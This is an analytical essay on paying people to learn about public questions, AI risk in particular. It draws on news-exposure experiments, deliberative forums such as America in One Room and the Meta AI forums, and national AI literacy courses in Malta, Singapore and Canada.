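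Familiarity with the outlet probably matters as well. Most students in Beijing were trying the outlet for the first time and liked it more than they had expected. The Fox viewers already had an opinion of CNN, and a month of watching it didn't change that opinion, though it made them more critical of Fox. These results fit the prediction that payment works best when people have underestimated the subject. Similarly, in Türkiye, the independent outlets were much less well known beforehand and gained more attention than the pro-government ones.

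The difference in effort may matter just as much. A student could keep up with The New York Times in less than five minutes a week, while watching CNN took nearly six hours a week, on evenings when people would usually have watched Fox. In Türkiye, the habit could continue with no effort, because people who had followed an outlet on social media would keep seeing its posts until they unfollowed it.

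The students probably saw much less news than the Fox viewers. At 5.6 minutes a week, they would have spent about 45 minutes on the site during the two months of paid quizzes, while the Fox viewers watched about 23 hours of CNN. The length of the programme may still matter. In Türkiye, opponents of the government who were assigned pro-government news thought worse of the ruling party after four months but better of it after seven. The four-week programme in the United States may have been too short for a similar change.

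Crowding out is a less likely explanation. Before the experiment, these viewers had watched less than half an hour of CNN a month, so they had little interest in it to lose, and going back to Fox returned them to their earlier habits. None of the three teams compared large rewards with small ones, so the size of the payment could have contributed.

#### Following news about AI

A sponsor who wanted people to keep up with AI risk could imitate the Beijing trial by choosing a good but little-known source, getting people to subscribe, and paying them for a few short quizzes that each require a look at the latest issue. New issues would keep arriving after the payments stopped. People who had never thought much about AI would probably respond like the students, while those who had long ago decided that the subject is hype, or that the industry is beyond saving, would probably respond more like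 the Fox viewers.

The results would probably be weaker than in Beijing, even among newcomers. Most of the participants there attended one of China's top universities, and in the foreign press they could read things that Chinese media could not report. Most countries don't censor news about AI, and people who skim the headlines already pick up some of it, so a newsletter would add less. People might also read about new products and skip everything about risk, much as the students given free software used it for YouTube.

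In Türkiye, the rewards lastingly changed political opinions mainly when the researchers assigned people to pro-government outlets. Those outlets covered a wider range of subjects, and participants found them more entertaining. An AI company could presumably produce a livelier newsletter on AI risk than most universities, and a programme that measured only how long people kept reading might well choose the company's newsletter.

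## Paid public deliberation

The adults in the news trials read or watched on their own. In a deliberative forum, citizens, usually chosen by lot, study a public question together, hear from experts and discuss it before giving their views. Organisers often pay participants for their time, but not for right answers.

### How a forum runs

Fishkin's Deliberative Polls are useful here because the organisers survey participants before and after they deliberate. One, America in One Room, brought 526 registered American voters to a resort near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked.

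NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, first surveyed a random sample of voters chosen to resemble the electorate in age, race, education, party and region. Those who came to Dallas received a booklet with the strongest arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views had checked it for balance. The participants then alternated between moderated groups of about 13 and sessions for everyone, in which experts who disagreed with each other answered questions the groups had agreed on. Each session lasted 90 minutes. At the end, the participants and a comparison group who had stayed at home filled in the same confidential questionnaire again.

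Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies aim for a joint recommendation. A Deliberative Poll doesn't ask people to agree, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. A jury has up to about two dozen members, while an assembly is larger and may meet over several weekends, as about 160 people did in British Columbia.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that forums weaken rational ignorance, because each person has one voice among a dozen or a few hundred instead of millions. In the inequality pB + v + w ≥ c, a forum increases p. But this may not give a selfish person much more reason to study. If a participant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the forum's conclusion, and the government has a 1 in 100 chance of following it, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times higher than for the citizen who was considering a course on AI risk, but it raises pB only from one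 cent to $1. People probably come because they like being heard, feel a duty to go, or get something in return.

### What people receive, and who comes

Public forums usually pay people a fee for attending, as courts pay jurors, rather than a prize. Climate Assembly UK gave its members £150 for each weekend in 2020, and France's climate convention paid the daily rate for jurors, about €86. The money covers some lost wages or childcare costs, and organisers hope it will bring in people who could not otherwise afford to attend.

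The voters in Dallas got a free trip. According to The New York Times' *These 526 Voters Represent All of America*, the non-partisan group Helena raised about $3 million for the event, or about $5,700 per participant. Many people thought the invitation was a scam, and NORC's staff called some of them up to four times to persuade them. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) reports that the organisers drew participants from a group in which 2,741 people completed the first survey, so about 19% of those people went to Dallas. Voters who had never attended college made up 10% of the participants, compared with 27% of all registered voters.

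A free holiday was therefore not enough to attract a full cross-section of voters. Cash might attract some of those who stayed away, because it could replace wages they would lose by missing work. The Dallas event didn't test this, because everyone received the same offer. An organiser could test it by randomly assigning invitees to be offered nothing, $100 or $300, and comparing who accepted, who turned up and how much they participated.

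### Reading and discussion

A booklet is much cheaper than a weekend of discussion, so a sponsor would want to know how much the discussion adds. Fishkin and colleagues report that people given only the information in earlier Deliberative Polls changed their opinions little or not at all. This is evidence about opinions, not knowledge, since a person could read that chatbots make things up, remember it for years, and still support the same policies. Reading may be enough to teach facts, even if discussion does more for civic judgment. A trial could test this by giving one group nothing, another the booklet, and a third the booklet and the discussion.

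America in One Room can't separate the two, because the participants had both and the comparison group had neither. (Participedia's entry states that both groups received the booklet, but the 2021 article by the researchers who ran the event states that the comparison group did not.)

Some of what people gain from discussion is hard to measure. Most of the participants The New York Times asked said they had not changed their minds. One of them, Bonnie Sumner from Colorado, still wanted to keep and adjust the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law. But after listening to a woman in her group, she understood how the law could leave someone worse off through no fault of their own. Her civic judgment improved, but an opinion survey would show no change, and a health policy quiz would probably not detect the improvement either.

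### America in One Room after a year

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 523 participants who completed the weekend and 844 voters from the same panel who stayed at home. The surveys took place before and after the weekend, in July and October 2020, and after that November's presidential election.

Over the weekend, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that most divided them, in a few cases because one party's support changed by about 40 percentage points. Ten months later, the participants had moved much of the way back, and the researchers found no clear lasting effect on their overall position compared with the people who had stayed at home.

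Fishkin and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because a forum is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. It isn't clearly a failure of civic judgment either, because people who forgot the arguments would give the same answers as people who remembered them but had since heard better ones.

The best sign of lasting knowledge comes from two questions the forum had not covered: which party controlled the House of Representatives and which controlled the Senate. Participants did no better on them at the end of the weekend than before it, but ten months later they had improved. Like the students in Beijing, they had probably learned more because they were paying more attention to the news. They were also more likely than the comparison group to follow the election campaign closely and to think their political opinions were worth listening to. If the free trip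 reduced anyone's interest in politics, the weekend seems to have more than made up for it. Still, two questions with so few possible answers are a very small test of knowledge, and neither requires reasoning.

The effects were concentrated among people with fairly moderate views, who had been less engaged in politics at the start. The change in how people planned to vote was also largest among those without a college degree. In Houston, by contrast, the weakest pupils lost the most. The difference may be that a forum has no pass mark, so nobody fails. But the event had its largest effects on the kind of people who were hardest to recruit.

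#### How much of the difference was due to the forum

The most striking difference was in how people intended to vote. In October 2020, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", but their own analysis explains only a little of it. They estimate that the change in policy views during the weekend made participants about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden. Even if all of those votes came from Trump, Biden's lead would grow by only 4 points, out of a difference of about 24 between the groups. Knowing more about politics, following the campaign and feeling worth listening to made people more likely to vote, but had no clear effect on their choice of candidate.

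Dropout probably doesn't explain the rest. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports that, of those who answered the survey after the weekend, 89% of participants (463 people) and 84% of the comparison group (710) also answered the October survey. The two groups still differed in age, education, party and other characteristics about as much as they had at the start. More people had dropped out of the comparison group earlier, when the number responding fell from 1,101 in the first survey to 844 in the second.

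How people joined the study is a bigger problem. NORC randomly divided the voters into two groups, but the participants were the minority of one group who agreed to fly to Texas to talk about politics, while the comparison group only had to answer surveys. People who accept such an invitation might follow an election more closely anyway. Fishkin and colleagues found that the two groups started out equally open to people who disagreed with them, and did not clearly differ on five of seven questions about politics. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A fairer trial would recruit twice as many willing people as it had room for and choose randomly who went.

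### Forums about AI

The Stanford lab that runs Deliberative Polls has also organised several on AI, mostly with technology companies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one the lab held with Meta in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed online how AI chatbots should behave. Software moderated the small groups, encouraged quiet people to speak and stepped in if anyone was rude. Another 1,108 people only answered the surveys.

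The pollster YouGov recruited both groups from people who had signed up to take online surveys, so they were not a random sample of the whole population. About a third of those it interviewed were interested in the forum, and 39% of those it then invited took part. At that rate, only about 13% of the people interviewed would have come even if YouGov had invited everyone who was interested. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they may have been unusually keen on technology. The comparison was fairer than in Dallas in one respect, because the people who only answered surveys had also said they were interested in taking part.

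Before and after the forum, participants answered five questions about chatbots, including what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" (presents something false as fact). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Country | All five questions, before | All five questions, after | Hallucinations, before | Hallucinations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 34% | 25% | 33% |
| Germany | 36% | 48% | 40% | 60% |
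| Spain | 35% | 45% | 29% | 46% |
| United States | 41% | 50% | 34% | 50% |

After a weekend on the subject, the average American participant went from about two correct answers to two and a half. Half of the Americans still couldn't say what a hallucination was, and only 24% knew what kind of data companies use to train large language models. Brazilians gained the least and did slightly worse on how chatbots work.

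Even these gains may overstate what the forum taught people. The figures don't subtract any improvement in the comparison group, and people often do better on questions they have seen before. Participants also chose "don't know" less often. Chang and colleagues think this shows people learned something new rather than corrected a mistaken belief, but some may just have become more willing to guess. If 20 people in 100 stopped answering "don't know" and picked one of four answers at random, about five more would be right.

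All the answers were in the briefing material, so some people may have learned them just by reading it. The second survey came too soon after the event to test durable understanding. None of the five questions was about the more distant risks of AI.

#### Later forums

Reports on newer forums focus on what people wanted from AI. Stanford and Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) lists the questions). Several other companies, including Microsoft, PayPal and the AI developer Cohere, joined them for a forum in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part. They were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones without safeguards, such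 as having to approve an action first. More companies will join a 2026 forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

A Deliberative Poll in October 2025 covered regulation, which is closer to the questions voters face. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The comparison groups had 273 and 67 people. With so few participants from Colorado, the poll could detect only large changes there.

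Governments and campaigners have held smaller panels. Eleven members of Britain's People's Panel on AI followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and 60 randomly chosen Belgians discussed AI over three weekends in 2024. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the residents worked more than 1,000 hours in total. That is about 25 hours each, or three times as long as a Deliberation Day.

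In a 2023 online survey, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to rank their concerns about AI. Participants didn't study the subject together first, so the survey can't show whether study or discussion improves understanding.

### Whether organisers steer the result

People at a forum depend on the organisers for most of what they read and hear. In a question-and-answer document about a later forum on climate change, Stanford University addresses the fear that participants could be manipulated through the facts, moderation and experts. The organisers reply that information alone can make people resist, while a long, moderated discussion with people of different views does the opposite. This may explain why people change their minds, but it doesn't show that what they heard was fair.

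The procedures in Dallas better address the concern that organisers steer participants. Experts from opposing sides checked the booklet, and participants chose which questions to ask. Over the weekend, participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four subjects, which would be surprising if the organisers had pushed one party's programme.

However, an organiser can influence a forum by choosing the agenda, even if every fact in the booklet is accurate. The 2023 forum with Meta covered twelve topics, such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them. The agenda did not include whether companies should release more powerful chatbots.

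After the weekend, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 percentage points higher in every country, and more of them had used a chatbot. Perhaps they had tried one and liked it. They also became more likely to agree that chatbots repeat biases in their training data, so they had heard about drawbacks too. But Meta benefits when people think well of AI, and before-and-after figures can't show whether the forum informed participants or just persuaded them.

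*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, which would remove an obvious conflict of interest. But Landemore also argues that such an assembly could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI, so people who oppose a slowdown would reasonably want a say in who chose the experts. To test for steering directly, organisers could have two teams with opposing views write separate booklets, then randomly assign one booklet to each small group. If groups with different booklets reached very different conclusions, the booklets would have strongly influenced them.

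### Whether the benefits reach anyone else

Even a fair forum directly teaches only the people who attend. At $5,700 a person, a weekend like the one in Dallas would cost $5.7 billion for a million people.

Meeting online removes the cost of flights and hotels. Fishkin and colleagues report that Stanford's platform has hosted up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups, and they see no theoretical limit on the number of participants because software moderates the groups. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of meeting in person. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern forums that rely on AI.

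Cheap moderation doesn't solve the problem of turnout. If only 13% of people would attend a free weekend of online deliberation, a country of 100 million adults would have 87 million who didn't take part, probably including most of those least interested in AI. Payment could help, since it has a better record of getting people to attend than of getting them to learn.

Some campaigners want to increase forums' influence rather than their size. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* campaigns to give local assemblies and global citizen deliberation a central place in international decisions about AI. That could give participants' conclusions more weight, but it wouldn't pass on their understanding to other people. Officials in Snohomish County can act on the 35 recommendations, but residents who were not among the 40 participants will know little more about AI unless someone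 explains the reasons for those recommendations to them.

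## AI literacy programmes and experiments on explaining AI risk

A national online course can reach far more people than a forum. To judge whether it teaches them anything about AI risk, its sponsor must know what they understood beforehand, but most polls on AI measure how worried people are rather than what they understand.

### What people fear and what they know

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In other polls the paper cites, about 60% of people worried about losing control of AI. Yet respondents in the five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.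 People can also report concern about AI without being able to say what might go wrong.

Asking people what they expect from AI doesn't measure their knowledge. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, cites a 2023 survey of American adults by the research group Rethink Priorities. In it, 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried little or not at all about its risks. Wilson concludes that the public doesn't appreciate the implications. That may be true of many people, but others may have thought about the implications and expect things to go well.

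Factual questions are more informative. Before the forum that Stanford held with Meta in October 2023, American participants were asked five questions about chatbots, and only 41% of their answers were correct. Chatbots have become much more common since then, so people might do better today, but using a chatbot doesn't necessarily teach anyone how it works. The questions also covered little of what people need to know to judge the larger risks.

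A quiz can test that knowledge without measuring how alarmed people are. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people tend to underestimate exponential growth and therefore dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress. One question could ask people to suppose that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months, and to say how many times longer the tasks will be after two years. The answer is 64, because there are six doublings. Someone who adds the first four months' gain six times will say seven. A person can answer correctly and still believe that the trend will soon stop.

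### What three governments offer

Malta, Singapore and Canada launched large AI literacy programmes in 2026. Malta and Singapore reward people for taking part, while Canada's courses are free but offer no reward.

| | Malta | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | May | September | September for students and teachers, December promised for the public |
| Length | About two hours | Varies across more than 200 courses | Three hours for students, 90 minutes for the public |
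| Reward | A year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal with Copilot | Six months of selected AI tools | None |
| How to earn it | Finish three short courses and pass their exams | Attend any of the selected courses | |

#### Malta

The University of Malta developed the course, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) runs it. Anyone in the country aged 14 or over can take it with an electronic ID, according to the Government of Malta's launch press release, *Malta first in the world* (2026). The three core courses cover AI fundamentals, everyday life and learning. MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, the official course page, adds that people may not sell or give away the subscription, and that MDIA is not obliged to extend it after 12 months.

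According to Zheng's *How to Claim One Year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta* (2026), learners watch short videos that stop for questions, read some text, take an exam for each of the three courses and fill in a final questionnaire. They then choose one of the two subscriptions and receive a code by email. A reporter who already used AI regularly took about an hour, half the official estimate. BusinessNow.mt's *I tried Malta's new AI literacy course* describes the quizzes as multiple choice.

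Malta's reward is generous for so little work. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts the cost of ChatGPT Plus at about $240 a year, so someone who was going to buy it anyway earns about $120 an hour. Deliberation Day would pay $150 for a whole day. But a person who has no use for a chatbot gains almost nothing from the subscription, whereas $240 in cash would be as useful to them as to anyone. The reward is therefore worth most to people who already like AI. In the laboratory experiments, promised rewards were most likely to weaken interest among people who were already keen. The people who are hardest to interest in AI also have the least reason to sign up.

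The course does cover some risks. Dylan Seychell explains in *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme* that his university team covered bias, privacy and misinformation throughout the course instead of in a separate module. The course repeatedly advises people in a personal crisis to talk to a human. BusinessNow.mt's reporter noticed frequent reminders not to give chatbots medical data, ID numbers or confidential information from work.

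These are mostly risks to the person using AI, who already has a selfish reason to learn about them. Seychell, the reporter and MDIA's course page don't mention people losing control of advanced systems, which is the kind of risk for which the case for payment is strongest.

The course's videos use AI-generated presenters, which would suit any programme on AI risk. The team uses them partly because it can then replace an outdated video within hours. Seychell also wants learners to practise questioning this kind of media while they watch it.

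##### The unpublished agreement

Malta has not revealed what it pays OpenAI. The opposition politician Darren Carabott asked for the agreement in parliament. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, replied in November that it contained commercially sensitive information, and offered to show it to Carabott in confidence. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* (meaning that the government refuses to publish the agreement) reports that the reply gave no details of the agreement's value, its commercial conditions or what each side must do.

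In announcing the partnership, OpenAI (2026) promises a free year to people who complete the course but gives no price either. The company's George Osborne predicts in the announcement that schemes like Malta's will "speed AI adoption". At the full retail price, 32,000 subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus would cost about $7.7 million. The actual cost could be much lower, since some people chose Microsoft's product and a company hoping to win long-term customers may charge little or nothing for the first year. Emerging Europe also notes that neither Schembri nor Osborne addressed what would happen in the second year.

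#### Singapore and Canada

Singapore rewards people for attending AI courses by giving them a choice of AI tools. Tan (2026), in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*, reports that eligible citizens aged 18 or over can choose from tools such as ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro. About 30 training providers run the courses, which range from using AI at work to advanced skills for specialist jobs. With so many courses, learners have no common syllabus, and attendance figures will show little about what they studied.

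The Singapore government also offers the AI Ready Quiz, a 12-question self-assessment that takes about 15 minutes and recommends courses. Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, said she hoped people would become more confident in using AI. Self-assessment may capture that confidence, but it measures understanding of risk poorly, because someone who learns how often a chatbot's confident answers are wrong might reasonably rate their own skills lower after a good course.

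Canada's courses, much like Malta's, teach people to assess what AI produces and to recognise bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) gives targets of up to one million students and more than 50,000 school teachers. Cole (2026), in *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month*, puts the cost of the whole initiative at $13 million. If it met both targets, that would be about $12 a person, and less if people who take the public course were counted. Malta's reward alone has a retail value of about 20 times that, though the two figures may be in different dollars and Canada may miss its targets.

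### What completion figures leave out

About 6,000 people finished Malta's course within 48 hours of its launch. After seven weeks, more than 29,000 had started and 15,839 had completed all three parts, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). Nearly half of those who had started had not yet finished the two-hour course, even with a reward worth up to $240, though some had presumably only just begun. By early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum, which is a high turnout for a country of fewer than 600,000.

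None of these figures measures learning. Suppose 100 people finish the course with an average exam score of 85%. They have learned little if they would have scored 80% before the first video, and a great deal if they would have scored 40%, but the government counts 100 completions in both cases. The completion count also includes people like BusinessNow.mt's reporter, who had spent months reading advice about AI, and anyone who had an AI agent answer the questions.

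Seychell's team plans to measure skills as well as completions. Every learner gets an anonymous profile of five skills: understanding how AI works, writing prompts, judging ethical questions, fitting AI tools into other work, and knowing when not to use AI. The last is the closest to civic judgment, though it is mostly about a person's own choices. Seychell said in May that the team would publish its measuring instrument later in the year so that other countries could test it.

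Seychell also says that the profiles indicate progress across the population. That requires measuring the same skills before and after the course, since a single profile shows only where a person ended up. Comparing early completers with later ones wouldn't be enough, because the first 6,000 were probably keener than average. Scores could fall as more ordinary learners joined, even if the course taught everyone equally well. Seychell acknowledges that he can learn less from his data about people who stopped halfway, and almost nothing about those who never started.

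The team could already run a follow-up test, because the first 6,000 people finished in May and six months had passed by mid-November. If the profiles are truly anonymous, though, the team will need a way to match each person's new answers with their old ones.

After the programme's three core courses, people can also take others on subjects such as work, job hunting and accessibility, but they earn only another certificate. These optional courses resemble the free-choice tests that psychologists use. If most people stop once they have the subscription, the reward was probably their main reason for taking part. That wouldn't prove the reward had weakened anyone's interest, because nobody knows how many would have continued after an unrewarded course. The completion figures Schembri gave to parliament cover only the core courses.

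#### Why Malta and Canada can't settle the question of rewards

If Canada, the unpaid group, eventually has a lower completion rate than Malta, the paid one, differences other than payment could be the reason. Canada's student course is 50% longer than Malta's, and students can take it only if their university or college has joined. Canada's public course had not opened when Malta announced its 32,000 completions. The Maltese were also already unusually keen on AI. Seychell cites European Union statistics for 2025 showing that 29.6% of Maltese workers had recently used generative AI at work, the highest share in the union and nearly double the average.

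Comparing Malta with Singapore doesn't help either, because one requires participants to pass and the other requires them to attend, and the rewards last for different periods. Canada could test a reward better by offering a subscription to students at some randomly chosen colleges and not at others.

A subscription to a better chatbot would complicate the results, however. Six months later, the rewarded students would have had months of practice with it as well as a stronger reason to finish the course. They might have learned from its mistakes, or come to trust it too much. Cash would avoid this problem. If the reward were a subscription, the researchers would need a third group who received it whether or not they finished the course.

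### Three minutes of reading about AI risk

Most government courses teach people to use AI safely. Campaigners have studied how to explain the larger risks, but they have mainly measured whether people become more worried or find a message compelling.

Wilson ran a pilot study in which 100 Americans each spent an average of three minutes reading one of four short texts. The first described experts' warnings. The second explained how an AI system might pursue its goals too literally and seek more resources along the way. The third compared superintelligent AI to adults whom a child must hire to run a company, and the fourth told a story about people gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% of the readers said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned. About 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

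The result is weak evidence even about concern. Wilson had no control group and, immediately after people finished the text, asked them how it had changed their minds. Most readers could have guessed which answer Wilson hoped for, especially the 20 who were friends and family. The other 80 came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

Wilson also reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on a statistic called Cohen's f, which was 0.228. But the way Wilson calculated it, f measures how much the average answers differed between the four texts:

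f = spread of the four group averages ÷ spread of answers within a group

f measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, so it can't show how much the reading changed anyone's mind. It would be zero even if all four had greatly alarmed everyone to the same degree. The story about gradually losing control may have worked better than the text about literal goals, but Wilson found that this difference could easily be due to chance.

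The pilot had no questions about what people had learned. Wilson had got the impression from conversations with sceptical friends and relatives that people doubt the risks because they don't understand them. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and a few factual questions would have helped to test it. If it is right, the readers who understood the text best should have become the most concerned.

A text can also make readers more worried about AI while leaving them with a worse understanding of the risk. One of Wilson's texts claims that large language models "have a goal to maximize a utility function" covering grammar, accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others, but it doesn't follow that the finished model has that goal. What goals a model acquires, if any, is one of the main uncertainties about AI risk.

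### Which messages people prefer

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant saw each message about three times on average.

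Jobs was the best-performing theme, followed by children, and existential risk did worst overall. The researchers write in their summary that existential risk ranked last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method is good at ranking messages but doesn't show how persuasive any of them is. A person who finds all four messages alarming still has to call one of them the least compelling. Each theme was also tested with only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist accounted for most of mental health's poor result. People who found the jobs messages compelling might still not act on them, since focus group participants tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected fears for their jobs with political action.

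Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise voters, so they recommend talking about jobs and children. Their results could also help a course recruit people. An advertisement promising to explain what AI might do to a reader's job would probably attract more people than one about extinction. The researchers cite evidence that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is a good reason to begin a course with a cloned voice or a child's chatbot.

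But the results are a poor guide to what the rest of the course should contain. People may learn least about existential risk on their own because they find it remote or unpleasant. Payment might therefore help most with this part of the course, as it helped people remember the answers to boring trivia questions but not interesting ones. A sponsor who dropped the topic because it was unpopular would be paying people to study topics they would have read about anyway.

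### How long a short text can change opinions

Neither Wilson nor Trippenbach and colleagues questioned people again later. The best guide to how long such effects might last is a study of newspaper opinion pieces (op-eds), *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned more than 3,500 Americans to read one of five op-eds or none. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions on railways, climate change, tax, health care for veterans and Wall Street. People spent an average of two to four minutes reading their op-ed, about as long as Wilson's readers.

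Immediately after reading, readers were between 0.28 and 0.70 standard deviations closer to the writer's position than people who had read nothing. About half of the effect remained ten days later, and it hardly shrank further by day 30. The effects were smaller in a separate group of more than 2,100 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals.

These results are much more convincing than Wilson's. Coppock and colleagues compared readers with non-readers, so they didn't have to rely on people's own accounts of how much their views had changed. They also asked everyone about all the subjects, and readers mostly changed their views only on the one they had read about. The main weakness is that people dropped out. For $1 each time, 84% answered the second survey and 69% the third, though dropout was similar whichever op-ed people had read. The libertarian Cato Institute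 paid the participants and employed two of the researchers, and its scholars wrote four of the op-eds, so it had an interest in the result. But it had agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

If a short text about AI worked as well as a typical op-ed, it might change opinions by 0.5 standard deviations at first and 0.25 after a month. The average reader would still be more concerned after that month than about 60% of people who hadn't read it, which is a large effect for three minutes of reading. But a month is too short to predict the effect at six months, and most of the change in policy views at America in One Room had disappeared after ten months.

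Lasting opinions are also poor evidence of lasting understanding. Coppock and colleagues infer that people read and understood the op-eds, because their opinions changed only on the relevant subject. But people can adopt a writer's conclusion without following the reasons, or remember it after forgetting the reasons. One op-ed criticised "alarmist claims" about climate change and stressed its natural causes. It made readers less inclined to see climate change as a crisis, which moved them further from the view of most climate scientists. If lasting opinion change is the measure of success, a text that exaggerated the dangers of AI or wrongly dismissed them could also succeed.

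### Testing what people learn from a course

To find out whether a course has a lasting effect, researchers would need to compare people who took it with similar people who did not. That is difficult in Malta, where the government has promised the course to everyone.

One way round this is to send text reminders to a random half of the people who have applied for Malta's course but not finished it. There were about 18,000 of them by November, so the government could remind 9,000. Reminders raised attendance at British adult classes by 7 percentage points. If they raised completion in Malta by as much, about 630 more people would finish. Six months later, the government could test everyone in both groups, including those who hadn't finished.

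Suppose the course raises a person's score by 10 points out of 100. Only 7 in 100 of the reminded people finished because of the reminder, so their group's average would rise by just 0.7 points. Researchers could recover the effect of the course with a simple division:

effect of finishing = difference in average scores ÷ difference in completion = 0.7 ÷ 0.07 = 10 points

This assumes that the reminders affect people's scores only by getting more of them to finish. It also requires a very large test. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.6 points between two groups of 9,000, so the government would need nearly everyone to answer. If only 900 people in each group answered, chance could produce a difference of almost 2 points, which would hide the effect of the course.

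Canada has an easier option because it plans to introduce its public course through community organisations, which will give feedback before the course opens to everyone. If more organisations want the course than the government can initially supply, the government could draw lots to decide which begin first, as Mexico did with the villages in Progresa. It could then test people at both sets of organisations before the second set begins. To measure results after six months, it would have to make the second set wait at least that long for a 90-minute course, and some of their members would probably find another one online.

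## Who decides the right answers, and what a fair trial would cost

A sponsor that pays for correct answers has to decide which answers are correct. Somin's main worry about paying voters to learn is that a government agency would make that decision and could favour one side (*Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*, The Volokh Conspiracy).

Caplan answers this objection in his proposal, reprinted in Bet On It's *A Cheap, Inoffensive Way to Make Democracy Work Better*. He argues that so many people would be watching a national test that any bias would attract attention, and that civics teaching is already so biased that a test could hardly be worse.

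The second reply fits badly with his complaint that students soon forget their civics lessons, because a slanted lesson that nobody remembers does little harm. Somin answered in The Volokh Conspiracy that people would have much stronger reasons to learn and remember the answers to a paid test, so the effect of any bias would be "enormously magnified". For example, if 5 in 100 people remember a misleading claim from a school textbook and 40 in 100 remember it from a paid test, the test has spread the claim to eight times as many people. Some would give the expected answer without believing it, which limits the damage. But a sponsor can't expect payment to make people remember only the true answers.

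Florida has tried something similar with teachers. The state designed a 55-hour online course and offered $3,000, or about $55 an hour, to the first 20,000 teachers to complete it (Najarro, 2023, *Florida Pays Teachers $3K For Completing Civics Training*). Every place was taken within about three months. By July 2023 the state had paid 11,000 teachers more than $33 million for this course and an earlier summer one (Florida Governor's Office, 2023, *Each educator earning a Civics Seal of Excellence Endorsement receives a stipend*).

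Five professors from Hillsdale, a conservative Christian college, taught some of the lessons, and a critic, Shawn McCusker, doubted that the course was balanced. Stephen Masyada, who helped develop it, replied that the written answers tested whether teachers understood the material, not whether they agreed with it. That is a good way to mark answers, but the state could still have chosen an unfair set of lessons.

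The course got the attention Caplan predicted, but the state kept the course. Florida has also accused the College Board's advanced US history course of ideological bias, and it launched a rival course in May 2026. *Florida Launches Rival to ‘Woke’ AP US History* (O'Neil, 2026) reports the launch approvingly. Public scrutiny can expose bias, but it won't settle disagreements about what a fair course looks like.

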